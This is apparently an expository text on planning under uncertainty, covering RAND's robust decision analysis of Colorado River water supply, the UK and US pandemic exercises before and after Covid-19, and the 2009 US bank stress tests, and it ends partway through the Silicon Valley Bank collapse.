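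In 1993, Bankes distinguished between two kinds of model. The first combines everything known about a system and, once validated, can be used as a substitute for it. The second, which he called exploratory, only shows what follows from a set of assumptions. For example, an exploratory model can show that a water plan fails if rainfall drops by 10%, even if nobody knows whether rainfall will drop.

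In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe their approach as running the analysis "backward". They start with a plan, often the one already in force, and look for the assumptions that would make it fail, whereas analysts usually predict the future and then look for the plan that suits it best.

Their clearest example comes from 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee that covered insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that without it, a future Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion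 and the share of uninsured losses Congress would pay. If the agencies had assumed almost any share other than zero, they would have concluded that the guarantee saved money, so nobody needed to predict the exact share. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though they are describing RAND's own work.

### Setting up the Colorado study

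The analysts began by sorting the problem into four lists, which practitioners call XLRM after the letters below.

| List | Meaning | Colorado study |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | Factors outside the planners' control | Streamflow, demand for water, future rules for operating the reservoirs |
| Options (L, for "levers") | Actions the planners could take | Conservation in cities and on farms, wastewater reuse, desalination |
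| Relationships (R) | How actions and outside factors produce results | Reclamation's computer model of the river |
| Measures of success (M) | What counts as a good or bad result | Water deliveries, reservoir levels, hydropower, recreation, ecology |

Reclamation already had a suitable model, the Colorado River Simulation System. It simulates the river month by month from 2012 to 2060, including 12 reservoirs, each with its own operating rules. The analysts ran it with 1,959 sequences of streamflow, some based on gauge records, some on reconstructed flows from earlier centuries and some on climate models. They combined each sequence with six scenarios for water demand and two for reservoir operation, which made 1,959 × 6 × 2 = 23,508 futures.

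The search for weaknesses focused on two measures. Flow downstream from the Upper Basin had to average at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over every ten-year period. For the Lower Basin, the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet. Pass-or-fail tests like these make thousands of runs easy to compare, but a drop of two feet in the lake's level, from 1,001 to 999, is enough to turn a success into a failure.

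### Finding and describing the failures

The analysts first tested the existing plan, which was to keep managing the river as before. It failed in many of the futures. A list of several thousand failures would not help a water manager, so the analysts used scenario discovery, a statistical search for a simple description of the futures in which a plan fails.

Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and an analyst suggests that it fails when average flow is below a certain level. That description fits 180 runs, and the plan fails in 150 of them. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description, here 150 ÷ 200 = 75 percent. Density is the share of runs fitting the description that are failures, here 150 ÷ 180 = 83 percent. The description misses 50 failures and includes 30 runs in which the plan succeeds.

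Raising either coverage or density usually lowers the other. If the analyst sets the flow level higher, the description might fit 400 runs, 190 of them failures. Coverage rises to 95 percent, but density falls to 47.5 percent, so a manager who saw these conditions developing would have about an even chance of a false alarm. Adding more conditions can sometimes improve both figures, but a description with nine conditions is hard to remember.

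A common algorithm for the search is the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with all the runs and trims a thin slice from the high or low end of one variable, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of remaining runs that are of interest. Repeating this step produces a series of increasingly narrow descriptions, from which people choose one.

The Colorado analysts found that the existing plan was vulnerable in the Lower Basin if flow at Lee Ferry, the dividing point between the basins, averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and an eight-year drought brought the average below 13 million. In the historical climate, below-average precipitation was enough to produce such flows. In the climate projections, which were all at least 2°F warmer, the river could run this low unless precipitation was at least 5 percent above the historical average.

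The analysts called this vulnerability "Low Historical Supply" because the records already contained such conditions. The Lower Basin's plan could therefore fail even if the climate changed no further. The Upper Basin's main vulnerability, "Declining Supply", involved streamflow patterns that appeared only in the projections.

A description can also show that several pressures are dangerous only in combination. RAND had earlier tested a 2005 plan by the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, in 200 cases. The agency counted a case as a failure if total costs, including the cost of shortages, were at least 20 percent above its best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 cases. Lempert and colleagues report that it did reasonably well unless three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10 percent, the amount of rain seeping into the aquifers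 fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. An agency that varied one factor at a time would probably have concluded that its plan was safe.

### Revising the plan

The next step was to add options and run the futures again. Stakeholders used a software tool to build four portfolios of options. One prioritized reliable supply and another prioritized the environment. An inclusive portfolio contained every option in either of these, and a common portfolio contained only the options in both.

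Each portfolio was a list of options, which the analysts had ordered by how much water each project yielded for its cost. Every year, a simulated manager checked three signposts: the level of Lake Mead, the level of Lake Powell upstream, and the streamflow of the previous five years. When these fell below their triggers, the manager implemented the next option on the list. The same portfolio might therefore lead to little construction in a wet future and nearly all of the listed projects in a dry one.

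In the futures with declining supply, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under the inclusive and reliability portfolios, which cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio protected the lake less well, but its cost stayed between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion. The common portfolio also limited costs, but it could do less to reduce shortages. Its advantage was political, because the inclusive portfolio contained projects that some stakeholders might never accept.

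No portfolio was best on every measure, but some individual options repeatedly proved useful. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists conservation in cities and on farms, and the desalination of groundwater. The states could start on these without first settling how dry the future would be.

The Inland Empire study shows more clearly how much the triggers contributed. The agency kept the near-term actions in its 2005 plan but added a check every five years on the gap between projected supply and demand, with corrective action if the gap passed a set size. That alone cut the number of high-cost cases from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency also chose to recycle more water and store more surplus water for dry years, which brought the number down to 25. Adopting every improvement on the list at once could have eliminated almost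 all the high-cost cases, but would have been much harder to carry out. These figures depend on the agency reading its signposts correctly and acting on them, so they are closer to an upper limit on what monitoring can do.

### Regret and robustness

Many analysts use regret to compare strategies across so many futures. As a formula, the regret of a strategy s in a future f is

R(s, f) = max over s′ of u(s′, f) − u(s, f)

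Here u is the payoff, and s′ stands for each of the available strategies in turn.

Under minimax regret, one freakish sequence of dry years among the 23,508 futures would decide which strategy is chosen. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making more often set an acceptable level of regret and count the futures in which each strategy stays below it. This method, a version of the domain criterion from decision theory, has the opposite weakness of ignoring how badly a strategy does in the remaining futures. A strategy that does acceptably in 850 of 1,000 futures and is ruinous in the other 150 ranks above one that does acceptably in 800 and is merely disappointing in the other 200. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding ruin should count the ruinous futures separately.

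Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, extended the Colorado work in 2015 by measuring regret as the extra annual supply the basin would have needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. He also looked at overinvestment. Leaving management unchanged did badly in the dry futures, and building everything immediately did badly in the wet ones, where most projects were unnecessary. The strategies with triggers had more even results. When Bloom made the triggers more sensitive, fewer futures missed their targets but the range of costs widened, so the choice of trigger still depended on how much the states would pay to avoid a shortage.

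### Adaptive pathways

In the Colorado portfolios, a strategy is a list of actions and a rule for starting the next one. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and three co-authors turned a similar idea into a planning method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which they illustrated with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. For each action, planners estimate the conditions under which it will stop meeting its goal. They then draw something like a metro map, on which each action is a line that ends where those conditions are reached and stations mark where planners can switch to another action.

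England's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, works in much the same way. The Thames Barrier has protected London from storm surges since the early 1980s. As the sea rises, the agency can raise the river walls, improve the existing barrier or build a new one, and each measure will be enough up to some sea level. The agency can put off choosing a final measure, but it has to know when waiting would make one of them impossible.

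That date depends on how fast the sea is rising as well as on how high it is. Suppose the present barrier can cope with one metre of sea-level rise, and a new one takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea is rising by 10 millimetres a year, it will rise 30 centimetres during that time, so the agency must decide when the rise reaches 70 centimetres. At 20 millimetres a year, the agency must decide at 40 centimetres. It therefore reviews the plan regularly. After its first ten-year review, it moved the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also has to keep land free for later defences, because a housing estate on the site of a future barrier would rule out that option.

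Bloom drew a comparable map for the Colorado. If the river stayed below its historical average and had a severe drought, the basin would need 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or reduced demand by 2030. The managers would then review the evidence. If supply seemed to be declining severely, they would need more than 3.6 million in the following decade.

But they might not be able to tell. Bloom modelled a planner who in 2012 assigns a 50 percent probability to declining supply, 25 percent to severely declining supply and 25 percent to everything else. She updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem as she observes the river's flow. In his example, the river is in severe decline. By 2040 she has ruled out the milder futures, but she is still unsure whether the decline is severe. River flow varies so much from year to year that a signpost may take decades to become clear. Large water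 projects can also take decades, so planners may have to start building before they know whether they need to.

### Objections to the method

Anyone who reports that a plan succeeds in a certain percentage of futures has given every future equal weight, even though analysts often say they don't use probabilities. The choice of futures then serves as a probability distribution that nobody has defended. In the Colorado study, 103 of the 1,959 streamflow sequences came from the gauge record, 1,244 from a reconstruction based on tree rings and 500 from a blend of the two. Only 112, or about 6 percent, came from climate models. A plan that succeeded in every sequence based on the past and failed in every one from a climate model would have a success rate of 94 percent.

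Careful analysts avoid combining all the results into one total. Bureau of Reclamation staff broke down many of their results by the source of the streamflow estimates, so readers who distrust one source can set it aside. Analysts can also ask how probable a bad future would have to be to change the decision. Bloom found that if severely declining supply had a probability of about 30 percent, all the options in the study together would probably be insufficient, and the basin would need more drastic measures such as water markets, new pricing or new technologies. This still requires a judgment about probability, but an easier one. Experts who can't agree on a number may still agree on whether it is above or below 30 percent, or at least know that this is where they disagree.

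Regret also depends on which options are compared, as the port's managers found with their sea walls. Analysts therefore usually add absolute measures, such as whether a portfolio keeps Lake Mead above 1,000 feet, which don't depend on the other portfolios. But if every plan fails in the driest futures, a pass-or-fail measure can't show which fails least badly, and regret can. When the two kinds of measure rank the strategies differently, it helps to find out which option or future causes the difference before choosing a ranking.

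The need for a usable model is harder to get around. Few organisations have anything like Reclamation's simulation of the river, though a small team can follow the same steps using its own judgements instead, as a later section describes. Even a good model has assumptions that are the same in every run. The 23,508 futures differ in water supply, demand and reservoir rules, but in all of them the simulated manager goes ahead with the next project whenever a trigger is reached. The simulation includes no lawsuits and no states that refuse to accept a smaller share. More runs would not have revealed this weakness, because the analysts did not list legal or political resistance as an uncertainty.

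It is also unclear how much the method improves decisions. RAND's own researchers say its effectiveness still needs a fuller evaluation. The water agencies that adopted it found it useful, but they had chosen and paid for it.

### The river since 2012

The Bureau of Reclamation said at the start that the study would not decide how to deal with shortages. The states and the bureau later developed some of the options that had looked worthwhile in most futures, but the drought continued, with a severity and length that *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) calls unexpected. From 2000 to the early 2020s, the natural flow at Lee Ferry averaged a little over 12 million acre-feet a year, below even the 13 million the study had used to describe a dangerous eight-year drought. In August 2021 the federal government declared the first official shortage in the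 Lower Basin. In July 2022 Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet, its lowest level since it was first filled in the 1930s and 40 feet above the study's limit.

This suggests that the analysts described the right danger, but it doesn't make the study a successful forecast, because they gave no probability for such a drought. Their results on conservation also look reasonable so far. According to Live Science's *A completely new reality*, the region's major cities cut their water use per person by up to 58 percent between 2002 and 2025. These cuts began a decade before the study, so it can't have caused all of them. Renee Obringer, a researcher at Penn State, told the site that further cuts by city residents would not be enough to prevent shortages.

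The simulated manager has been the least realistic part of the study. The river's real managers could see the reservoirs falling for two decades, but they had to negotiate each reduction among seven states, Mexico and the tribes with rights to the water. The shortage-sharing rules that the states and the federal government adopted in 2007 run only through 2026. Berggren's *Creating a Sustainable Future for the Colorado River* describes Reclamation's work on their replacements, with Lakes Powell and Mead at historically low levels.

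Planners on the river have kept using these methods. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California began stress-testing its long-term plans this way in 2010. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes an analysis, finished in early 2020, that tested the district's 2015 plan against a wide range of futures and used the weaknesses it found to suggest what the district should monitor.

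## Pandemic exercises before and after Covid-19

Crisis plans can fail because people can't carry them out, just as the Colorado River's real managers could not act as promptly as the simulated one. Governments hold exercises partly to find such problems in advance. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, and the United States did so in 2019. Both exercises exposed serious weaknesses, many of which remained when Covid-19 arrived.

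### How the British government plans for emergencies

British planning starts from a risk register, a list of the most serious emergencies that could strike the country, with estimates of how likely and how harmful each would be. The Cabinet Office (2026) explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* that the full register is classified and covers the next two to five years. The National Risk Register is its public version. For every risk, officials and experts write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst form of the emergency that they consider plausible. Planners use it to judge how much to prepare, for example how many hospital beds or mortuary places they might need.

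Each risk has a lead department, which writes the plans and leads the response if the emergency happens. The health department leads on pandemics. From time to time the government tests its plans in a national exercise, and the organisers write an after-action report. In the follow-up, somebody has to pay for the recommended changes, make them and check that they work.

Shell's planners wrote several scenarios for the same market, but the British register had one reasonable worst case for each risk. Any mistake in that case could carry over into the plans, stockpiles and exercises that departments based on it. Officials had assumed a pandemic would be influenza. The public register of 2017 had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, but put the likely toll of an outbreak at no more than about 100 deaths.

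The influenza scenario was far worse, with half the population falling ill and 2.5 percent of those people dying. For the 2016 exercise, planners cut the death rate to 1.5 percent to allow for antiviral drugs, which still implied about 450,000 deaths. Scaling that figure to the original rate gives about 750,000.

### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), more than 950 people took part. They came from the health service, the devolved governments, 13 government departments in London, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of councils, emergency services and others that plan for emergencies in their area. The exercise was larger and more realistic than a table-top exercise. Most players stayed at their usual workplaces, telephoned and emailed one another, and held meetings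 in real time. Ministers and officials met four times as COBR, the government's emergency committee, and eight simulated journalists rang press offices and published stories about what they heard.

The disease was "swan flu", a strain of H2N2 influenza that had appeared abroad in June. The exercise began in the seventh week of Britain's response, when manufacturers had not yet delivered a vaccine and hospitals expected to be full within days.

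On the first day, the players decided to consider population-based triage, which means rationing hospital care when there isn't enough for everyone who would normally get it. NHS England, which runs the health service, told the public about this and cancelled planned surgery. Public Health England, which gave the public health advice, kept issuing its usual messages, and one of its regional offices posted that the UK was "well prepared for Swan Flu". Members of a focus group who read the announcements thought some people would suspect a cover-up.

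Officials in London also struggled to find out what was happening. Some local reports described the situation as under control and others as close to catastrophic. Local groups were working from at least three sets of figures, all drawn from the same data.

The health service planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that care homes could take them. Nobody could say how many places there were, because private firms ran much of the system. COBR expected the armed forces to supply medical staff, drivers, prison officers and guards for pharmacies. Several services were therefore relying on the same limited pool of troops, who would be falling ill too.

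Public Health England judged the command structure sound but concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 lessons.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019, with the main exercise over four days in August. In the scenario, tourists carried a new H7N9 influenza home from China, and doctors found the first American case in Chicago. The forecast was 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with 12 states and many local health departments, hospitals and companies.

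The department's draft after-action report, dated October 2019, describes confusion over which federal agency was in charge, too little money for the response, manufacturers that could not make enough protective equipment, and inconsistent guidance to states about closing schools. *The New York Times* published the draft in March 2020, after the same problems had appeared in the real response. That month the White House moved leadership from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and states were bidding against one another for masks and ventilators.

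The agencies had only about three months between the draft and the first reports from Wuhan, too little time to build factories or pass a budget. Britain had more than three years after Cygnus, so its record is a better test of follow-up.

### Planning for influenza

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for preparedness and the UK second. But Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, found in *Module 1* (2024) that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone Covid-19. She criticised the country for having prepared for the "wrong" pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

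The choice of influenza mattered partly because Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs that work against it, and drug companies already knew how to make influenza vaccines. More importantly, the planners assumed that a virus would spread through the population whatever the government did. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports the Inquiry's criticism that planners prepared for the effects of a pandemic and did not consider suppressing it, because they regarded some illness and death as inevitable.

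Cygnus could not have tested that assumption, because it started in week seven, when the virus was already widespread and players did not have to trace contacts, restrict travel or expand testing. The government's scientific advisory group did not meet during the exercise, and players received its conclusions in a briefing pack. In early 2020, however, ministers had to act before scientists knew basic facts such as how often people without symptoms passed on the virus.

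The Inquiry's later report on testing describes the consequences of this. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but Britain had no widespread system of testing, tracing and isolation for several months. The Inquiry considered Singapore, Australia and Germany better prepared, and their death rates were markedly lower in the first six months. Those countries differ from Britain in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how many deaths a better plan would have prevented.

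I think rehearsing for the wrong disease explains less than people often suppose. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, British health officials held a smaller exercise, Alice, on an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. They agreed, among other actions, to compare quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been in contact with a case. But the exercise did not change the national strategy.

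### Lessons left undone

Many findings from Cygnus, and from Cygnet, the table-top exercise that preceded it in August 2016, closely match what happened later. Most of the right-hand column below comes from the Inquiry's report on healthcare, which The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026) summarises. The entry on social care comes from The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*

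| What players found in 2016 | What happened when Covid-19 came |
|---|---|
| The health service had not finished its plan for a surge of patients | Hospitals could not admit some patients, particularly to intensive care |
| Public Health England had yet to define who would get protective equipment from the national stockpile | Health workers did not have enough protective equipment at the start |
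| Nobody could measure the spare capacity in social care | Scotland had not finished the work of expanding it |
| Officials did not understand how the public would react to their decisions and messages | The "stay home" message may have kept people with heart attacks away from hospital |

The Herald reports that when Covid-19 struck, Scotland had not completed eight of the 22 recommendations, including one on fit-testing, which checks that a mask seals against the wearer's face. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that the UK-wide work was already two years behind schedule by 2019. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal then delayed it further, as officials turned to possible shortages of medicine, food and fuel.

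The lessons were also easy to put off. In the sixth, for instance, "further work is required to consider surge arrangements", led by NHS England. None of the 22 has a deadline or a cost, and Public Health England left each organisation to decide whether to act. A minister could have checked whether somebody had followed an instruction such as "fit-test every intensive-care nurse by March 2018". Journalists and other outsiders would also have needed to see the report, which the government did not publish until October 2020, months after *The Guardian* had printed a leaked copy.

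Finishing the list would not have solved everything. According to the Irish Times, the health service entered the pandemic with few beds, most of them occupied, and many unfilled jobs. A better surge plan might have helped the service move nurses to where patients needed them most, but it could not have provided thousands of new ones.

### The lockdown nobody rehearsed

On 23 March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home, a decision Hallett calls "hitherto unimaginable". Most children stopped going to school, much of the economy closed, and the state began paying the wages of millions of people.

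The Cygnus players did not face widespread school closures. In their briefing, the government wanted schools to stay open, and only 250 in England, about 1 percent, had closed. Public transport was running as normally as possible. One of the 22 lessons was that the Department for Education should study how school closures would affect society, but nobody in the exercise had a reason to work out how to teach children at home or replace their exams.

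This gap probably followed from the influenza strategy, because planners who believe they can't stop a virus have little reason to study the consequences of trying to stop it. Better follow-up would not have helped much, because hardly any of the 22 lessons addressed the question. Somebody had to ask what ministers would do if they found several hundred thousand deaths unacceptable, just as Wack's team asked Shell's managers what would have to happen for oil to stay plentiful. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* says "groupthink" weakened the advice ministers received. Hallett therefore recommended regular use of red teams, groups whose job is to challenge a plan's assumptions.

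### What the planning achieved

Cygnus still had value, because only two of its 22 lessons, both about antiviral drugs, depend on the disease being influenza. The others concern issues like staff absence, school closures, prisons and excess deaths, which could be problems in any severe pandemic. The planners also got the scale roughly right. In one part of the material, they told players to expect between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. Civil Service World reports more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, though these came over almost four years instead of one wave.

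Some of the follow-up was also useful. Public Health England had recommended preparing changes to the law in advance, and officials drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. In 2020 they adapted it as the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week. During Cygnus, prison staff sat on some local coordinating groups for the first time, and organisers in one region said this had produced good contacts.

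This is a reasonable defence of rehearsal, though it does not show how many lives Cygnus saved, if any. After the exercise, 93 percent of participants who gave feedback agreed that it had generated important lessons, but organisations can fail to act on what their staff learn. An exercise may even do harm if leaders count the event itself as preparation.

### Exercise Pegasus

Britain's next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, took place between September and November 2025. The health department led it, and it covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new disease on three separate days. A minister told the House of Lords that each phase involved 6,000 professionals, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Cygnus had relied on guesses about how people would react, but the organisers of Pegasus ran 16 focus groups and four surveys,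 in which 2,000 members of the public took part.

The simulated disease this time was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. It killed mainly infants, children and teenagers, according to Gândul's *Regatul Unit simulează o uriașă pandemie*, a Romanian article based on reporting by *The Telegraph*. In the first phase, the virus had spread to Malaysia and Singapore, and ministers could discuss whether early travel restrictions would keep it out of Britain. By the second phase, schools had closed and crowds were protesting against social distancing. The third phase included a national lockdown and fears of food shortages if the virus infected British pigs.

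Pegasus therefore covered much of what Cygnus had left out. Peter Horby, who directs the Pandemic Sciences Institute at Oxford, thought an enterovirus was a good choice because it was a realistic threat but different from recent ones. The exercise still carried some risk of rehearsing the last crisis, since a respiratory virus that leads to school closures and a lockdown is fairly close to what happened in 2020.

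In the Lords, Baroness Finn objected that the organisers had held the exercise on separate days, weeks apart, whereas a real pandemic exhausts people because it doesn't stop. The minister replied that the main purpose of exercises was to make sure processes were in place and people knew one another. Lord Scriven, a vice-president of the Local Government Association, said that local resilience forums understood their roles better after Pegasus but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. If he is right, some of the benefit may already be disappearing.

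The government has not yet published its after-action report. The Inquiry wanted findings within three months of an exercise, according to a question to ministers in Parallel Parliament's *Infectious Diseases* (2025). The UK Government (2025) replied to the Inquiry that publication might take up to 12 months. Live play ended on 5 November 2025, and ministers have promised the report for winter 2026, about a year or more later. They could justify the delay by citing a fourth phase, on recovery, which they had planned for summer 2026. But the slow follow-up to Cygnus is a good reason to publish the findings from the earlier phases separately.

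Some changes have come sooner. The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, drew on early findings from Pegasus. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* lists plans for test and trace services that can operate on a large scale, wider stocks of protective equipment, and a draft bill covering many kinds of pathogen. Officials will also prepare options for restrictions on daily life in advance. Many of these are still promises, and the government has given itself until 2030 to complete the improvements in England.

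In emergencies that affect the whole country, the Cabinet Office now shares leadership with the responsible department. It has written internal plans with triggers for taking charge. The government has promised a national exercise every year until 2030.

### The National Capabilities Assessment of 2026

An exercise on one disease can miss a weakness that would matter in an outbreak of another, and no government can rehearse every emergency. Britain therefore also assesses its capabilities, the things the state must be able to do in a crisis, such as sheltering people who have left their homes or managing a large number of deaths. Many emergencies require the same capabilities. A later section shows how a small team can use scenarios to list the capabilities it needs.

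The National Capabilities Assessment of 2026 covered 23 response capabilities. Officials compared each with what the reasonable worst-case scenarios would require, and for the first time a dedicated red team, supported by the Government Office for Science, challenged their conclusions. A parallel assessment covers the capabilities of local resilience forums, including their ability to deal with floods, fuel disruption and excess deaths, the last of which overwhelmed local responders in Cygnus.

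The method still depends on the reasonable worst cases. Before 2020, such an assessment could have rated the country highly on distributing antivirals without anyone checking whether it could test a million people a week. The Cabinet Office now considers all five routes by which a disease can spread, and it is reviewing whether to use several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. It is also working with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that would compare capabilities with a broader range of scenarios.

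The assessment is internal, so the public can't see which of the 23 capabilities were weak. The Cabinet Office reports only that the government is "actively addressing the systemic findings". Hallett recommended an independent statutory body to scrutinise this work. So far the government has promised a series of independent panels, and it held a pilot in December 2025.

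## Bank stress tests and bank failure plans

In 2009, American bank regulators estimated how each of the country's 19 largest banks would fare in a recession deeper than forecasters expected. Unlike the British government, which keeps its National Capabilities Assessment internal, the regulators published each bank's results. They gave banks that needed more capital six months to raise it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has since made such tests routine, and a large bank's result now helps determine how much capital it must hold.

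A bank's capital is roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes. A bank that holds $100 of loans and owes $93 to depositors and others has $7 of capital, so its loans can lose $7 of value before it owes more than it owns.

### The test of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not know which banks could survive the recession. According to Ross, Rhee and Metrick's *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C* (2015), the Treasury needed to convince the public that banks could withstand even a very bad economy. The stress test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, covered every American bank holding company with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

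The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) sets out two scenarios. The baseline is the average of professional forecasts, and the "more adverse" scenario is a longer and deeper recession.

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
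| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

Shell's planners had refused to give their scenarios probabilities, but the regulators used forecasters' errors since the late 1970s to estimate about a 10 percent chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in their adverse scenario. They wanted the scenario to be severe but plausible, and said it was not a worst case.

Each bank then estimated its losses on 12 categories of loan and on its securities. The regulators gave the banks starting ranges, such as losses of 18 to 20 percent on credit-card lending over two years in the adverse scenario, and a bank needed strong evidence to submit a lower figure. The five banks with the largest trading businesses also had to estimate their losses if market prices moved as they had in the second half of 2008. More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts compared the banks'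 estimates with their own and adjusted them.

The regulators judged each bank partly by its ratio of common equity, the capital that belongs to ordinary shareholders, to its risk-weighted assets. Risk weighting counts an asset for more if the borrower is more likely to default, so a business loan counts in full and a US government bond counts for nothing. A simplified example shows how a scenario changes the ratio:

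- A bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $7 billion of common equity, so its ratio is 7 percent.
- In the scenario it loses $10 billion over two years. Its income and reserves cover $4 billion of this, which leaves a loss of $6 billion before tax.
- At the 35 percent tax rate used in the test, the loss after tax is $6 billion × 0.65 = $3.9 billion. The bank also pays $0.3 billion in dividends on preferred shares.
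- Its common equity falls to 7 − 3.9 − 0.3 = $2.8 billion, or 2.8 percent of risk-weighted assets.

The 2009 test required at least 4 percent at the end of 2010, so this bank would have to raise $1.2 billion. If the regulators had estimated its losses at $8 billion instead of $10 billion, it would have finished with 4.1 percent and passed.

The Federal Reserve estimated that the 19 banks together would lose $599 billion in the adverse scenario and have $363 billion of income and reserves to absorb the losses. Ten banks needed a total of $185 billion more common equity than they had held at the end of 2008. By the time the results came out in May, the shortfall had fallen to $75 billion, because some banks had sold businesses or arranged to exchange preferred shares for common ones. Citigroup's shortfall fell from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion. Exchanging shares gives a bank more common equity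 to absorb losses but brings in no new money.

Unlike the lessons from Exercise Cygnus, these findings came with deadlines. Each of the ten banks had an amount to raise, a month to write a plan and until 9 November to carry it out. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to banks that couldn't raise it privately. Nine of the ten raised it privately, and GMAC, a car-finance and mortgage lender, took capital from the Treasury.

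### How the scenario compared with events

Unemployment reached 10.0 percent at the end of 2009, slightly above the adverse scenario's 9.7 percent, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. But house prices in ten large cities fell by only about 2 percent that year, far less than in even the baseline scenario. Economic growth was also higher than in the adverse scenario.

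The banks lost less than the test had projected. The GAO halved the test's two-year loss rates to get a rough figure for 2009. The adverse scenario then implied losses of 3.5 to 4.25 percent on ordinary mortgages, and the 19 banks actually lost 1.9 percent. Credit-card losses, at 10.1 percent, were slightly above their implied range. The OCC (2010), which supervises national banks, called the first year "far more benign" than the adverse scenario. According to the GAO, the Federal Reserve never published a comparison for the full two years, although the GAO had recommended one.

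Many observers complained in 2009 that the stress test's adverse scenario was too mild, mainly because of its unemployment figure. But the loss rates mattered more to the banks. The test assumed that banks would lose 9.1 percent of their loans over two years, more than in the worst years of the 1930s, when unemployment reached about 25 percent. A stress test can therefore be harsh even if its scenario is not, and the reverse is also possible.

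Banks, regulators and credit-rating agencies told the GAO that publishing the methods and results had strengthened confidence. Their opinions are some evidence, but the Treasury's promise of capital also reassured investors, and the two effects are hard to separate. A 2014 study of share prices by Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares in banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse when the results came out, so the test gave investors new information.

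The effect on lending is less clearly good. In a 2018 study of the 2009 test and its successors, Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found that tested banks lent less, particularly to riskier borrowers. Banks may have become more careful, as regulators wanted, but one purpose of the 2009 test was to keep banks lending in a recession.

### Stress tests and Silicon Valley Bank

Congress made stress tests a legal requirement in 2010. The Federal Reserve now tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets under a baseline and a "severely adverse" scenario. The Financial Services Forum (2025), which represents the largest American banks, describes the severely adverse scenario as 28 economic and financial variables over 13 quarters. Since 2020, the fall in a bank's capital ratio in this scenario has set the size of the buffer the bank must hold above the legal minimum of 4.5 percent.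 The ratio of the bank in the example fell by 4.2 percentage points, so the bank would need a ratio of about 8.7 percent, plus an allowance for planned dividends. A bank that dips into its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

On 10 March 2023 California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had about $212 billion in assets. Its customers were mostly technology and life-science companies, and most of their deposits were above the federal insurance limit. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rise, such bonds lose value because investors can buy new ones that pay more. If a ten-year government bond pays 1.5 percent and the market rate rises to 4 percent, its price falls from $100 to about $80. The government will still repay the full $100 after ten years, but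 a bank whose depositors want their money now may have to sell at $80.

SVB announced on 8 March that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on the 10th. The two amounts together were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits.

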